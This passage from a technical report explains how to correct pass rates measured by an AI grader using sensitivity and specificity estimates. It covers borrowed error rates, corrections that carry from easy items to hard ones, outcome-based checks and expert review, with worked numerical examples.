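The bounds usually come from earlier tasks, and a few tasks can't reliably show how far the next one might differ. If the new task is like a random draw from the same population as K earlier ones, its Sp falls outside the range of the earlier values with probability 2/(K + 1), which is 50% with three earlier tasks and 10% with 19.

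In Fiedler's benchmark results, for example, Mistral Large passed 70% of Gemma 3's biology answers. In the other three combinations of subject and model, Mistral's sensitivity was between 0.89 and 0.99 and its specificity between 0.40 and 0.57. Correcting the 70% pass rate with values in those ranges puts Gemma's accuracy between 26% and 59%. Its true accuracy was 77%, which is outside that range because Mistral's sensitivity on these answers was only 0.75.

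### When assumed error rates are wrong

A developer with a few target labels can combine them with assumed error rates. The constrained-likelihood method of Shen and colleagues, described earlier, takes its ranges for Se and Sp from the target's own labels. If each range has a 75% chance of containing the true value, there is a 44% chance that at least one misses. But a near miss adds little error, and restricting Se and Sp to these ranges removes a lot of noise.

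Borrowed values are riskier because they don't improve as target labels arrive. Shen and colleagues analysed the extreme case, in which the developer fixes Se and Sp. This helps when samples are small, but if the fixed values are wrong, the estimate stays biased even as the numbers of human labels and AI marks both grow, so fixing them hurts when samples are large.

Their formulas show how accurate the borrowed values must be. The table applies them to the example grader with 1,000 AI-marked outputs and a true pass rate of 50%. The last column gives the error in Sp at which fixing the rates stops being worthwhile, assuming Se is right.

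| Human labels on the target | Standard error, rates estimated | Standard error, rates fixed correctly | Tolerable error in Sp |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8.9 points | 2.5 points | 0.11 |
| 50 | 5.7 points | 2.4 points | 0.07 |
| 200 | 2.9 points | 2.1 points | 0.04 |

Borrowed error rates help when there are 20 labels, even if the specificity (Sp) is off by 0.1, but with 200 labels the same mistake makes the estimated pass rate about 5 points too high, which is more than the standard error the developer was trying to reduce.

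The true pass rate determines which error rate matters more. When 90% of outputs are good, an error in Se biases the estimate nine times as much as an equal error in Sp. A developer testing a system that rarely fails should therefore be most careful when estimating the share of good outputs that the grader wrongly fails. Shen and colleagues prove these results only for fixed values, not for ranges, and leave the transfer of error rates between tasks to future work.

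### Outputs that people can't judge reliably

Some outputs are too difficult for the available labellers to judge, such as a long mathematical proof or a plan whose flaws only a specialist would notice. More labels don't help if they are unreliable. The developer can learn a correction on easier items, where people can recognise a good answer, and apply it to the harder ones.

A correction learned on easy questions can work on hard ones because some grading errors have little to do with difficulty. For example, if a grader overrates long answers by the same amount on both, the same correction for length works on both. Errors that come from not understanding the answer should become more common as questions get harder, so a correction learned on easy questions may not fix them.

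Two results described earlier fit this second pattern. Patwardhan and colleagues (2025) found weaker agreement on outputs from more capable models, and GPT-4o had chance-level accuracy on the subtly wrong answers that Tian and colleagues (2026) used. Neither result isolates the effect of difficulty, because outputs from more capable models also differ in style, and Tian and colleagues had no matching set of obvious mistakes for comparison.

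If errors grow with difficulty, a correction from easy items can make the estimate less accurate. Take the grader that fails 95% of bad outputs with blatant mistakes and 45% of those with subtle ones. Suppose people can label only the blatant cases, so the developer sets Sp to 0.95. On a hard batch where half the outputs are good and every mistake is subtle, the grader passes 72.5%. The correction raises this to 79%, further from the true 50%.

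A developer can check for this problem before relying on the correction by dividing the labelled items into levels of difficulty, learning the correction on the easier levels, and testing it on the hardest level that people can still judge. Suppose Se stays at 0.9 while Sp falls from 0.9 to 0.8 to 0.7 over three levels. For a fourth level that nobody can label, where the grader passes 60%, keeping Sp at 0.7 gives a corrected pass rate of 50%. Continuing the trend to 0.6 gives 40%, and a steeper fall to 0.5 gives 25%. The developer can justify reporting only a range from 25% to 50%, and the true rate could be lower if Sp falls below 0.5.

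Some outputs that are hard to grade, such as forecasts and program repairs, can be checked later by how they turn out. The sales trial at Amazon was one such check, although sales depend on more than the relevance of search results. Often, only outputs that someone used can be checked this way. If a grader passes 60% of outputs, the developer uses only those, and 75% of them turn out well, the true pass rate for all outputs could be anywhere from 45% to 85%, because the 40% that the grader failed are never checked. Using a small random sample of the failed outputs, where that is safe, would narrow this range.

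Costly expert review can correct the labellers' errors as well as the grader's. The developer has ordinary labellers mark 200 outputs and experts review a random 20 of them in depth. The estimate is the grader's average mark, plus the labellers' average mark minus the grader's on the 200 outputs, plus the experts' average mark minus the labellers' on the 20. In the earlier example, where labellers accept one in five bad outputs, experts who recognise the mistakes would overturn about one label in ten.

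With 20 reviews, the estimate of the resulting 10-point error would have a standard error of 6.7 points, and there is a 12% chance that the reviews would include no overturned labels. With 50 reviews, the standard error falls to 4.2 points and the chance of finding no overturned labels falls to 0.5%.
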